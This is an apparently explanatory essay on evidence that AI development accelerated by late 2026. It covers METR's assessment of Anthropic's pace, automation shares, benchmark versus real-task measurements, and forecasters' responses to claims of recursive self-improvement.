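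Forethought had already replied that companies could use part of each improvement to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain in efficiency could cut a two-month training run to about twenty days and still leave a tenfold gain for a better system. This would delay an explosion without preventing it. But training can't get shorter forever, so Ord's argument holds against a literal singularity. It is much weaker against the more modest claim that AI could improve a thousandfold in a year. That requires only ten doublings, which would take less than a year if the software became twice as good every five weeks.

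### Measurements that would narrow the range

AI companies already have much of the information needed to estimate r more accurately, or could collect it. Cunningham and colleagues published a list of what they would like to see, and these items matter most for the disputes above:

- **Training efficiency since 2024.** Outsiders don't know how much computing power went into recent models, which is one reason why estimates run from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year. Measurements at several model sizes would also show how much of the progress needs ever larger computers.
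- **Research effort.** Companies could publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI systems that do research, and how fast each is growing. To turn spending into effort, they would also have to correct for changing wages and chip prices.
- **The value of extra researchers without extra chips.** A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. That would be expensive. A much cheaper version would ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.
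- **The gain from one model to the next.** A randomised trial could measure how much more research people complete with a new model than with the previous one. This would replace the staff surveys behind the 9% figure.

The experiment with staff and chips would probably help the most. A software explosion depends on what r would be if computing power stopped growing, but better data on past progress can only show what r was while computing power was growing.

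The speed of progress doesn't measure r. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a "reproduction number" for AI research, which plays the same role as Yudkowsky's count of how many further improvements each improvement triggers. In the paper's simplest model, making researchers more productive speeds up progress without changing whether improvements build on one another, so a company could double its pace and still have a self-improvement loop that dies out.

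## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

By late 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI development had sped up at one company, Anthropic, but much less agreement about the cause or how far the speed-up would go. Several heads of AI companies had already announced that the singularity had begun.

### What the executives said

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts his idea of the singularity with Kurzweil's. Kurzweil expects an unmistakable break, after which nobody can predict progress. Altman wrote in 2025 of a "gentle singularity" that unfolds gradually, while people stay in control and daily life still seems normal. Almost any new AI ability could count as a sign of a gentle singularity, so it is hard to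 say what would show that Altman is wrong.

Elon Musk, whose company also develops AI, gave a different reason for concluding that we are in the singularity. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes his post: "AI is already superhuman at many things." By that test, the singularity could have begun in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying we were "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which puts the event in the future.

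Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most precise claim. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. He did not say that this had already happened.

"Recursive self-improvement" is almost as loosely defined as "singularity". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defines it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. By that definition, it arguably began when programmers first used AI to write code for AI systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for a system that designs its successor without human help, and Axios notes that people still choose the research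 goals and check the results. Axios describes the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Few of the older writers would have accepted such a modest definition, but researchers can at least try to measure that acceleration.

All these men have a commercial interest in the subject. Investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into start-ups that promise self-improving AI, and in November Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest share offering ever. The executives' statements have some value because they know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't, but such statements are a poor substitute for data.

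### Automation and pace

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had done, so mistakes in those ratings could distort the figure.

Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work would not measure how fast AI improves. Suppose a company with a fixed staff and a fixed number of chips gains 15 points a year on some index of AI ability. AI then takes over a growing share of the work and, on a very generous assumption, does it instantly.

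| Year | Share of work that AI does | Points gained if research gets no harder | Points gained if each point takes 35% more work every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 26% | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 45% | 27 | 15 |
| 3 | 59% | 37 | 15 |
| 4 | 70% | 50 | 15 |

In the third column, the pace rises only while AI's share of the work rises. If that share stayed at 26%, the company would gain 20 points every year from then on, faster than before but no longer accelerating. In the last column, AI does more of the work each year but the pace stays the same, because the extra help only offsets the growing difficulty.

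The last column also shows that the company would have gained only 4.5 points in year 4 without AI, so sceptics can't conclude from steady progress that AI is contributing nothing.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the pace of AI development. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys to METR's researchers, who also interviewed about 15 key staff. METR published its report on 5 November. It doesn't accept payment for its work, according to KSL, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

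The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adopted Epoch AI's method but relies mostly on its own internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's comparison, in which the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. METR judged overall that the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

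Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reasons for that wide range. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

The case for acceleration depends heavily on three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at the public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos in spring 2026, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Including the internal models makes that reading much harder to defend.

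A one-time jump can be mistaken for a faster rate of progress. If a normal year brings 15 points, a sudden extra gain of 13.5 points would make that year look 1.9 times as fast as usual, but the next year could be normal again.

The index may also miss gains in the ability to do AI research, which matters most here. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that one of the unreleased models was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month of progress, but scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He suspects that Anthropic built the model for internal research and didn't try to give it many general skills.

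### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think these factors could have kept it going. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026.

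That percentage applies to October, not the whole year. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic also credited people with the jump in the spring, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos model. Taken literally, the title implies that the jump supplied about six extra months of progress, more than half of the roughly eleven extra months METR found over the year. Human research would then account for much of the measured acceleration, even if AI was responsible for most of it by the autumn.

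Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company removed the details because they were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but METR says the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

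The staff's own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. Amdahl's law applies here too. Someone who does half of her work 12 times as fast, and the rest at her usual speed, is only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

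In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey for its sample size and the way it framed its questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Controlled trials avoid some of these problems, but recruiting developers for them has become harder. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment to measure how much AI tools speed up software developers (METR 2026). Developers increasingly refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These developers probably gain the most from it, so METR believed its results underestimated the speed-up and called them unreliable.

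### How Anthropic and METR can both be right

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, the company said that its models had not reached this threshold, and in September it still found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. METR's finding of a doubling in November is compatible with this, although it seems to contradict it.

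METR's estimate of 1.9 covers the whole acceleration, whatever caused it, while Anthropic's threshold of two covers only the part due to AI. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, and AI would have multiplied that by about 1.6, which is below the threshold. At the top of METR's confidence interval, the same calculation gives slightly more than two, so Anthropic may have crossed its threshold without being able to tell.

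The estimates also have different dates. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated the total speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and at 1.7 in that for a later model, Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 because it included newer models. A doubling that appears only in the latest data has not been sustained for long.

The two organisations still partly disagreed. METR thought the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration under way. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold. McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

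### One company and the whole field

Epoch AI's public index shows little sign that the world's best AI systems are improving faster, though we might expect them to be if one leading company has doubled its pace. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

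Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. If the top score rises 15 points a year, a company that starts 13 points behind can gain 28 points in a year just by drawing level, without making the top score rise any faster.

This can't be the full explanation if Anthropic's unreleased models are better than any the public has seen, as Rodriguez reports. In that case, the public index should rise above its trend once Anthropic or a competitor releases models that good. If the index is still rising by 14 to 16 points a year at the end of 2027, METR's finding will look much less important.

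The field has also sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI estimates that its top score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI systems could do very little research. *METR Time Horizons* reports a similar change in METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. The horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterward. The post predicts slower growth once companies use a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. Companies can easily increase that computing power tenfold while the share is small, but not once it is large.

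Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's November 2026 update, which Williams cites, still puts the horizon's doubling time since 2024 at three to four months, so it doesn't show a clear further acceleration in 2026.

It could easily miss one, though, because the measurement is so imprecise. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers more than a year of progress. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not tell how much harder a task would have to be for the model to fail.

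### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

Data on the tasks researchers actually give AI look much less impressive. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's monthly success rates on its researchers' own tasks from January to July, broken down by task length. Naam read the figures as roughly flat. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

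OpenAI published a longer series in November with a new method, and Google DeepMind released similar figures for a single period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 16 minutes includes his upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as high.

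Some of this gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times, which AI would close in about seven months if it improved as fast on real tasks as on METR's.

Naam replies that AI doesn't improve that fast. By his reading, the length of the tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is his most important point, but four months is a short time. Researchers probably also give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement.

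Short tasks can still add up to a large speed-up. If a researcher hands over forty 15-minute tasks a day and 80% of them succeed, she gets eight hours of finished work, minus the time she spends checking. METR heard that Anthropic's AI mostly helped in this way, by assisting people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". Naam's figures are therefore strong evidence against the idea that AI is already doing research alone, but they don't refute METR's estimate of the pace.

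A small experiment supports this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to establish a success rate, but the result suggests that being able to carry out a study is not enough to produce a good one.

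Naam also reports an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding, which ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training. A company could still have spent more on staff, data or experiments.

### How far forecasters moved

METR's report led several forecasters, many of them surprised by it, to expect fully automated AI research sooner. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes the AI Futures Project's new, earlier dates and says that Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate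 AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting and that most of them should have changed their minds months earlier.

Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that automation could be nearly complete by the end of that year. A straight line from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August would reach 100% in February 2028, so his dates don't require an extreme extrapolation. But they depend on the remaining tasks being no harder to automate than the ones Claude already leads. Companies usually automate the easiest work first, and the last few tasks can slow down the rest.

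METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view had changed several times as it learned more.

### Whether AI research will follow mathematics

The AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes at length, thinks mathematics shows what will happen next. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and within about three years it had apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel says AI has made similar progress wherever people can check answers and let it practise thousands of times, including in programming contests. He thinks AI research is also such a field, because much of its progress comes from trying many fairly easy ideas and connecting ideas in neighbouring subjects.

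He then estimates how much work an automated researcher could do. Today's systems work at about ten times human speed, he says, and they don't stop for nights or weekends. A week has 168 hours, about four times a normal working week, so each system could do roughly 40 times as much as a person. Patel rounds this up to 50. These automated researchers could then build tens of thousands of times more practice environments for training the next system.

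The main weakness is the comparison with mathematics, because large AI experiments can take weeks and the automated researchers would all have to share the same chips. Choosing a good question is also hard to practise because nobody can quickly mark the answer. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed on open-ended questions.

Being easy to check doesn't guarantee rapid progress on a task. METR's agents made gains on NanoGPT, but those gains levelled off. Patel could reply that mathematical AI also seemed stuck at times until a better model arrived. His argument is probably right for the parts of AI research that resemble a contest, but the public data don't show how large those parts are.

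### Steady progress and sudden progress

Smith doubts that the dispute matters, partly because of the same history. In three years, AI went from failing at addition to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, and nobody counts that period as an intelligence explosion. He thinks steady progress at that rate would be enough to make AI superhuman in most fields.

A steady rise on Epoch AI's index represents exponential growth in what AI can do. Naam notes that a gain of about five points has corresponded to a doubling in the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. At 15 points a year, that length grows eightfold every year, at least on benchmark tasks, without any intelligence explosion.

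Smith is right that sceptics could be correct about self-improvement and still live to see machines far more capable than people. But under a steady trend, people can make a reasonable guess about next year's systems, which they could not do in the singularity Good and Vinge describe. Slowing research would also have different effects in the two cases. Smith points out that halving the pace might only delay an intelligence explosion from 2032 to 2037, whereas with steady progress he thinks the extra time could let safety research catch up.

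He also questions whether smooth progress in AI would change the economy smoothly. Studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines found that a technology usually does little for a given kind of work until it becomes good enough to be worth adopting. Productivity in that work then rises quickly for a short time and levels off. Smith calls these bursts "little local Singularities". If AI follows the same pattern, work in one occupation might be transformed within a few years while work in another barely changes, even if AI's average ability rises at a constant rate.
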